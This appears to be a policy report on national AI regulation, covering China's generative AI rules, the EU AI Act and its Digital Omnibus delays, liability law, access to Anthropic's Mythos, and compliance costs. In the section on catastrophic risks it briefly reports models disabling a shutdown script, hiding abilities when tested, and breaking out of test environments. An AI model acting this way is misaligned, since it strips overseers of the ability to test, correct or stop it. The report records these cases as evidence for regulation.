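The first change helps makers of narrow tools more than companies building a rival to ChatGPT, because a chatbot that answers questions about anything can influence opinion. But lawyers Zhang interviewed said that since late 2023, many companies have only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office instead of waiting for a licence.

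Another draft rule would have required all training data to comply with the government's information controls. Chinese companies, like American ones, were training on internet material that included sites censored in China. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the rule would have set them back months, and officials did not put it into effect.

In 2023 China's economy was slumping, youth unemployment had passed 20%, and the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to the country. Beijing therefore dropped rules that threatened growth but kept its ban on political content.

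### Does leniency give Chinese companies an advantage?

Zhang argues that light regulation helps China's AI companies, at least for a while. The government invests in these companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them strictly unless they threaten social stability. By softening the 2023 rules, it signalled to investors that AI was safe to back, and to agencies and courts that they should go easy on AI companies. European companies face heavy duties under the AI Act, and American companies face lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. Chinese companies have less to worry about on both counts, so they can move faster.

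She does not recommend this leniency, which may leave regulators unprepared for an accident. She notes that Beijing has often reacted to trouble late and then harshly. In The Strategist's *Regulators give Chinese AI companies a helping hand*, she adds that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench their power and eventually stifle innovation.

She has good evidence that the rules are lenient, but weaker evidence that they give Chinese companies a competitive advantage. She compares legal burdens but does not measure how much sooner a Chinese company launches a product because its burden is lighter. She also wrote in early 2024, before the labelling rules and the guidelines on agents.

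Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, argues that China already has security assessments, filing, technical standards and government oversight. She is responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation, coordination among democracies and finally agreements with China. Carr objects that this treats China as the last country to adopt a system others must build first. She accepts that China's assessments differ from Amodei's evaluators but thinks they serve some of the same purposes.

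Chinese officials mostly check a chatbot's answers to sensitive questions, whereas the evaluators Amodei proposes would work inside a company and look for dangerous behaviour. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors for safety tests, but The Straits Times found no Chinese proposal for independent monitors inside companies.

Zhang and Carr could both be right, because Carr is describing the duties on paper and Zhang is asking how strictly officials enforce them. Neither account supports the view of some advocates of dominance that China is an unregulated rival. American Global Strategies, for example, called Chinese industries very lightly regulated. Those advocates could make the narrower claim that Beijing won't let safety rules slow its companies by much, which the events of 2023 support. But that claim justifies less deregulation. It might be a reason for Washington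 to avoid rules that delay companies by months, but it is a poor reason to drop testing, filing or labelling, since Chinese companies do all three and still compete with American ones.

### Answering to officials, but rarely to users

Chinese AI companies disclose a great deal, but mostly to the government. They give the Cyberspace Administration of China their security assessments and the details of their algorithms, while the public sees little more than a list of approved services. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not require an official to approve their models.

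AI companies must give users a way to complain, and users can also sue. When Zhang wrote, nobody had used China's new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringing anyone's rights. She thought the courts were following Beijing's growth policy. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man could own the copyright in an image he had made with AI, and the presiding judge explained that copyright protection would encourage people to use AI.

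Courts have since ruled against AI companies, though the damages have been small. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a company's image generator had infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The judges relied partly on the 2023 rules. They found the company careless partly because it had no complaints channel and had not labelled its images. The court ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400.

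Users harmed by a chatbot's mistakes have a harder time in court. In a case reported in January 2026, a chatbot gave a man wrong information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be mistaken. He sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against him. It held that the promise did not bind the company and that, because the chatbot was a service rather than a product, he had to prove fault. The American judge in the Character.AI case was more favourable to the injured side on whether AI is a product.

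A larger gap in the 2023 rules is that they exempt products for businesses. They would probably not apply to the hypothetical hospital agent that injured sixty patients if a Chinese company sold it only to hospitals. The patients could sue under China's Civil Code, and officials could punish the company under cybersecurity law. But the company would not have needed the CAC's approval to sell the agent, even though the agent could do far more physical harm than a chatbot that discusses politics.

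### How far the rules reach catastrophic risks

TC260's 2024 standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. It omits helping someone build a biological weapon and escaping human control. Zhang found that some leading Chinese models, about as capable as GPT-3.5, had never undergone rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remains. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment.

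Chinese officials and their advisers do write about these dangers, mainly in a series of safety frameworks that TC260 prepares under the CAC's guidance. In the first, from 2024, they said they could not rule out that a future AI would copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets that version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

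TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. Its opening principles put innovation and development first, but they also call for timely action against risks to human survival, and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. They call for more study of norms for catastrophic risk that everyone could accept, which officials and their advisers have yet to settle.

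But the frameworks have little legal force. Haynes Boone, a law firm, describes the first one as non-binding guidance, and a standards committee cannot fine anyone. They may still influence later rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260 and its yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. The May guidelines on agents name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

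China has much stronger requirements than California for what chatbots tell the public. But for now it requires less of companies on catastrophic risk, since Chinese law has no clear equivalent of the binding safety frameworks under California's SB 53.

### What Xi wants, and what outsiders can know

In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI is a "strategic technology" in which China must win superiority, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, judged that he had gone further on safety than in 2018, and possibly further than ever before.

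Xi repeated both themes at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called AI a new engine of growth, insisted that it stay under human control, and hoped that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". State media take the same position. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) wrote in Global Times that China refines its rules in parallel with its companies' progress. Xi could call for both speed and stability in a speech, but the officials who revised the generative AI rules in 2023 had to choose between them, and they mostly chose speed.

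How they reached that decision is largely hidden. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that the fullest public account of the 2025 Politburo session is Xinhua's summary. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* observes that the Chinese government can settle its internal differences quickly and in secret. Outsiders have to infer what happened by comparing drafts with final texts. Zhang concludes from the 2023 revisions that officials who wanted growth had prevailed over those who wanted control, which is plausible, but there are no public minutes or voting records to confirm it.

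The same secrecy makes it hard to predict how China would respond to American restraint. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. His colleagues might take that warning as a reason to be cautious or to build a Chinese equivalent of Mythos as fast as possible.

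## Have more cautious governments kept their rules?

If competition makes governments accept more risk, as the race models predict, it should also make governments that trail the United States and China less cautious. The European Union is the best test, because in 2024 it passed the broadest AI law of any large economy. It has since postponed many of that law's duties and abandoned a companion law on liability. But it has kept its rules for frontier models, and from December 9, 2026 its revised liability law should make it easier to sue over defective software.

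### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and leaves most others alone. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, which come in two kinds. Some are safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. Others influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

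Suppose a German company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Under the high-risk rules, it must first:

1. identify the risks to applicants and reduce them;
2. check its training data for errors and bias;
3. write technical documentation and make the software keep logs;
4. design the software so that a person can oversee and overrule it;
5. test its accuracy, reliability and security;
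6. assess whether it meets the legal requirements, and register it in an EU database.

The company carries out the assessment itself. Makers of many medical devices need an outside body to do it.

Separately, all developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The hypothetical Corvane would find it harder to avoid testing for break-ins than in California, because the law requires testing and the Commission's AI Office can demand access to the model and examine it.

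The fines are also much larger than California's. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum for banned practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for a breach in the 3% tier.

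### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to delay and simplify the AI Act. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rule | Original start | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
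| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | In force on the original dates |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 | In force |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | In force, after four extra months for older systems |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of people without their consent | None | In force since December 2 |
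| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The 16-month delay for hiring and lending systems could exempt some of them for much longer. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the six duties above, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

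Legislators also softened some duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission had wanted to go further and pass this duty to governments. It had also proposed to end the duty to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that their makers judge harmless. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept milder versions of both duties.

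Enforcement became stronger in one area. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's offices in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

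### Why did Brussels retreat?

Officials mostly blamed practical problems. The AI Act sets goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to specify how engineers can reach them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that the Commission had also missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and that several countries had not yet chosen an enforcement body. Legislators wrote in the regulation that such delays had created a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

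These problems explain only part of the retreat. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's original plan, under which the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council turned these into fixed dates, so the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready sooner. Missing standards also do not explain why companies needed a weaker duty to train their staff.

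Fear of falling behind probably contributed to the delay. When the European Commission proposed it, it warned that the practical problems risked "slowing down innovation". Two months earlier, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that politicians presented the final package as "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She thinks the AI Act overregulates and considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time.

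In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed a delay. It seems to have given in to industry, although the standards bodies had missed their second deadline in the meantime. The final text also moved machinery from the AI Act's main regime to the EU's machinery law, a change that suits Europe's machine builders. Officials must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

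American pressure is harder to measure. The Trump administration treats European technology rules as trade barriers and has threatened tariffs over them. But if the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have relaxed the duties on general-purpose models, since most leading Western developers are American. Instead, it left those duties alone and gained more power over the same companies' products. The delayed high-risk rules weigh more on Europe's own banks, employers and manufacturers. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay.

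Practical difficulty is the best-supported explanation for some delay, while competitive fear and lobbying help explain why legislators chose the longest delay available and also relaxed other duties. The more interesting result for the theory of races is that Europe kept its strictest rules for frontier models, where competition between countries is fiercest. It may have done so because it has little to lose. Mistral, its only prominent developer of large models, trails the American developers, so strict frontier rules mostly burden foreign companies. Europe's firmness is therefore weak evidence that a leading country would be as firm.

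The temptation to weaken safety rules may grow as Europe tries to catch up. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, politicians across Europe demanded AI that no foreign government could switch off. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes a Commission package, published nine days before the shutdown, that aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and other software over a decade. The Commission had not settled how to pay for it. These plans do not require weaker safety rules, but they may create European companies that lobby for them. The economist Cristina Caffarra, a critic of the package, said the Commission had weakened its preference for European suppliers under pressure from Washington. If she is right, American pressure had more effect on Europe's industrial plans than on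 its frontier rules.

### One liability law dropped, another kept

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove that someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what the AI did.

In its annual work programme of February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the proposal that October. The announcement came on the day JD Vance attacked AI regulation in Paris, but this is weak evidence of American influence, because the Commission prepares its work programme over months. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure had caused the EU's turn towards lighter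 regulation. The proposal had been stuck for more than two years, and many governments and companies doubted that it was necessary once the EU had revised its product liability law. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake that would benefit large technology companies. Disagreement among legislators was an obstacle, but the Commission could have kept negotiating, as it often does with stalled laws, and its decision to stop fits its new emphasis on simpler rules.

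The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which it had adopted in October 2024, before the retreat began. Repealing it would have required a new law. The directive imposes strict liability, so claimants need not prove carelessness. It also explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, a question American courts have not settled. People can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software.

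If Corvane's agent had injured the sixty patients in Europe, the patients would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused their injuries. But a court could order Corvane to hand over evidence, and could presume a defect if Corvane refused. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

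Another route to compensation depends on the AI Act. Courts presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so people injured by such systems cannot yet rely on a breach of those duties.

The directive also leaves a gap that the abandoned proposal might have narrowed. An applicant who is turned down for a job because of a biased hiring tool has usually suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, so product liability does not help. She can sue under discrimination law, but she may struggle to find out how the tool ranked her.

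The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, so an agent launched earlier would generally fall under the old law. Each country must write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve had draft laws, and the other twelve had done less. Germany has since passed its law, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) says it will cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

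A government that is late in putting a directive into national law weakens its citizens' position, because an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the government may owe compensation for the delay.

### Did the rules get Europe access to Mythos?

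Rules help little if a foreign company can ignore them. Anthropic's Mythos raised this problem in 2026, when European officials feared that the model could find weaknesses in their banks and power grids but had no way to examine it. The Decoder reported in the spring that Politico had contacted eight cybersecurity agencies and only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model.

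European finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May. Anthropic declined a parliamentary invitation because of the short notice. IAPP quoted Regnier as saying that once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access."

On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to its programme for selected partners. This was closer to an offer, although news reports often call it an agreement. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source who said the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access. Regnier confirmed only on September 10 that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it,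 according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine.

The timing is consistent with the Commission's new legal powers having given it leverage. Anthropic made the offer two months before those powers began and gave access five weeks after they began. Anthropic had reason to take the powers seriously, since it sells Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public.

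Other facts suggest that the AI Act may not explain ENISA's access. The Act gives its inspection powers to the AI Office, while ENISA got access through negotiation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* treats the episode as an early example of the Act at work, but notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. OpenAI gave ENISA its new model about a week after release without a public dispute. Britain, which has no comparable law, did better than the EU. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had already published results on an early version of Mythos by mid-June. The institute had technical staff whom AI companies already knew and trusted, whereas the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36.

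European law also cannot easily make an American company do what American law forbids. The June shutdown came less than two weeks after Anthropic's offer, and European officials could only wait for the Commerce Department to reverse its decision. The AI Act probably gave Europe more bargaining power with Anthropic, but no control over the US government.

### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. After it won, ministers kept putting off the bill through 2025. In February 2025 they also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, as did the United States. Competition is a likely cause of the delay, since ministers were seeking American investment, but they were also preoccupied with a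 dispute over AI and copyright.

After the Fable shutdown, British politicians talked even more about capability. Nolan quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, telling reporters that the country's AI capability was the "central question for our national security and defence". Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of building competitive AI, even though it had never passed the promised safety law.

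South Korea went ahead with its AI Basic Act, which legislators passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. Companies must manage risks and provide human oversight when their AI has a major effect on people, for example in health care, hiring or lending. They must label AI-generated content, and developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It also wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and it used the same law to support the industry.

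Japan relies mainly on cooperation. In early 2024 a group in the governing party proposed binding duties for developers of frontier models, with penalties. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, has no penalties. Under the act, companies should cooperate with the government, and officials may investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and product safety still apply, so companies remain accountable for some harms.

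All of these governments have found it easier to abandon proposals than to repeal laws. Britain's promised bill, Japan's proposed penalties and the EU's AI Liability Directive never became law. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act but did not repeal it, and South Korea's law took effect on time. If the AI race is making governments less cautious, it may do so mainly by preventing new rules, which attracts less attention than repealing old ones.

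### Do European rules spread abroad?

Supporters of strict European rules often argue that the rules also protect people elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to obey European rules. If making a separate version of its product for Europe would cost too much, the company follows the same rules everywhere. Foreign legislators may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already comply with them.

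AI seems well suited to this in some respects. Cooley points out that the AI Act covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. Training a frontier model is so expensive that companies build one for the whole world, so a safety test that finds a dangerous flaw for the AI Office can also protect a hospital in Ohio. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes how to comply with the Act.

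It is hard to say how much signing changed what the companies did, because several of them had published safety frameworks before the European duties began, and California soon required similar frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies can also treat Europe differently when a rule applies to a product's features or its sale. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", though its complaint was mainly about data protection law. A company can certify a hiring tool in Germany and sell an unchecked version in Texas. Europe's duties to test frontier models are therefore more likely to spread through the market than its rules on high-risk uses.

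Legislators outside the EU have a mixed record of following its approach to AI. South Korea's category of high-impact AI resembles the EU's high-risk category, and in December 2024 Brazil's Senate approved a bill based on levels of risk. Colorado's 2024 law, which the state postponed, also resembled the EU's approach. Japan and Britain, which both know the European market well, chose not to follow it.

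Europe's delay makes its example less persuasive. Legislators who might copy the high-risk rules cannot yet see whether they work, and opponents can point out that the EU found them too hard to apply on time. South Korea's requirements for AI systems used in hiring and lending carry weak penalties, but they took effect almost two years before the European ones are due to begin.

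## Do accountability rules slow AI companies down?

Europe's legislators postponed their high-risk rules partly because companies complained about the cost. Advocates of dominance fear the same burden in the United States. Whether rules slow companies meaningfully, as Abiri's second premise holds, depends on the size of that burden, which varies by the kind of rule. Reporting duties cost the largest developers almost nothing, but product-safety paperwork can cost a small company a tenth of its revenue. Waiting for official permission can delay companies of either size by months. Lawsuits can encourage research or stop it, depending on how much companies expect to pay.

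### What compliance costs in money

The most quoted estimate for the AI Act is that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system. It comes from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission before it proposed the law. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, concluded that the law would cost more than €30 billion by 2025, apparently by applying the 17% to all European investment in AI.

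CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called this a gross exaggeration. The expensive duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be about 10% of the total. The 17% figure also assumes a company that does nothing the law requires, whereas most companies already check that their software is accurate. If a tenth of AI spending went to high-risk systems, and compliance added the full 17% to that tenth, the average cost would be 1.7% of AI spending. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites 17% as the possible cost for an AI system.

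Although the average cost is low, it can be high for a company that makes only high-risk software. A hypothetical German start-up with 20 employees and €2 million in annual revenue, whose only product ranks job applicants, would need a quality management system: written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and correcting its product. CEPS estimated that setting one up from nothing costs between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The start-up would spend between a tenth and a sixth of its annual revenue on setup before it could sell anything under the new rules.

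Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's paper, had put the cost for a small business at up to €400,000 and defended counting the cost of the quality management system. Commission staff replied in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Both could be right, depending on the company. A manufacturer of medical scanners has had such a system for decades, but a two-year-old software company probably doesn't have one yet, so the cost falls hardest on newcomers.

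The industry estimate is higher for later years. The German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm, interviewed 23 AI providers, including Mistral. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the two groups estimated that complying through the planned technical standards would cost small and medium-sized companies at least about €200,000 a year. The groups wanted fewer standards and a later deadline, and the providers were predicting costs they had not yet paid. Legislators have since simplified some of the paperwork. Eunews (2025) reported that the Commission expected its concessions to smaller companies to save them at least €225 million a year in total.

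The compliance burden looks very different for frontier developers. There seems to be no careful estimate for California's SB 53, and the nearest substitute is a rough one for New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year afterwards. Rinehart opposed the bill and took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable it was. The version he used also required regular outside audits, and New York amended the law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

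Even the highest of these figures, 2,810 hours, is tiny for a frontier company. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, that time would cost $281,000. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $75,000 a minute, so the company would spend $281,000 in less than four minutes. That budget covers running models for customers as well as training them, but $281,000 is also tiny compared with spending on training alone. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, and about $5 billion on research computing overall.

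| Company | Compliance cost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring start-up, setting up | €193,000 to €330,000 | Its yearly revenue of €2 million | 10% to 17% |
| Hiring start-up, later years (CEPS) | €71,400 | The same | 4% |
| Hiring start-up, later years (industry) | €200,000 | The same | 10% |
| Developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold | $281,000 | Yearly revenue of $500 million | 0.06% |
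| OpenAI in 2024 | $281,000 | Final training runs, $500 million | 0.06% |
| Anthropic in 2026 | $281,000 | Computing, about $40 billion a year | 0.0007% |

Estimates of compliance costs deserve little trust. Biden's Commerce Department thought its proposed reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that three trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart also cites a federal audit of 200 official paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But even if the RAISE estimate were a hundred times too low, the true cost would be only 0.07% of Anthropic's computing budget.

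The cost of testing itself is the more serious omission. Spending 1% of Anthropic's computing budget on safety tests would cost $400 million a year. A company can keep that cost low in California, but not under the AI Act, which requires testing. The extra cost is small for companies that already test for serious risks. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and several rivals already followed. Anthropic had an interest in binding its less careful competitors, for whom the law would cost more.

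Smaller model developers mostly escape these rules. A single training run at California's threshold cost about $70 million in mid-2024, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide to an earlier version of the bill. A company that can afford such a run can also afford a compliance officer. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, had $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025, but Epoch AI records that it spent $183 million on research computing in the same period. The $281,000 would be only a slightly greater burden for Z.ai than for Anthropic.

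### What waiting costs

Delay is a bigger threat to a frontier company than paperwork. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2025, an average of $375 million a month. If delaying a new model by a month cost it only 1% of an average month's revenue, it would lose $3.75 million, more than ten times the highest RAISE estimate. Rivals would also have an extra month to catch up.

Most of the rules in force don't make frontier companies wait, since neither SB 53 nor the EU's frontier rules require a licence. Companies making high-risk products may need longer to prepare, since the German interviews suggested that a company needs six to twelve months to implement one technical standard. The standards bodies were considering about 35 standards. No company would need all of them, and engineers can work on several at once, but a start-up has few engineers to spare.

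Abiri goes further and argues that clear rules often speed companies up, because managers can plan around a known procedure. His best example is the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before the change to about 9.9 months after 2012, while it approved more drugs. A licensing office with money and a deadline can evidently work much faster. But ten months is still a long time in AI, and the drug companies would have reached the market sooner with no review.

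The same problem affects his evidence from Britain. Since 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, has run a "sandbox" in which selected companies can test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40% compared with the usual process, and companies that entered it raised about 15% more money. This shows that a helpful regulator is better than a slow one, but the comparison doesn't include companies that never needed authorisation.

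Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. IBM reported that new data standards cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use, but it adopted the standards voluntarily, and it sells tools for managing AI. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as early evidence about AI rules. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth.

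China is a more relevant case. Abiri writes that Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, waited about six months for its security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork. Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023, but the generative AI rules took effect only in mid-August, and approval came about two weeks later. Baidu therefore probably spent much of that time waiting for the rules, which suggests that unsettled rules can delay a company more than strict ones.

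So Abiri has good evidence that clear rules are better than vague or improvised ones, but much less evidence that they are better than no rules. The first claim is still useful to a government that intends to regulate. In June 2026, Anthropic lost 18 days of sales under an order it could not have anticipated from any published standard. A known test with a fixed deadline might have cost it less.

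### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The AI Act is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on innovation. The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. It restricts what any company may do with Europeans' personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue.

The most alarming study is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and afterwards new apps arrived at roughly half the earlier rate. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply as the total number of new apps, which suggests that the law didn't mainly discourage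 bad apps. Developers can rarely tell in advance which app will succeed, so a rule that deters many attempts also deters some successes. Using a model of the app market, the economists estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

The study lacks a good comparison group, as it partly acknowledges, because the GDPR applies worldwide to apps with European users and so potentially affected almost every app. A response published by the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused most of the drop. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps built for outdated versions of Android, its first clear-out on that scale in a decade. On one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store shrank by only a few per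 cent around the time the law took effect. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Google store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to drive out a third of the apps.

Even so, the GDPR discouraged some developers. Janßen and her colleagues surveyed 650 app developers in Germany, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law's requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed any developers who had given up altogether. These answers make a real loss likely, but they don't support a figure as high as a third.

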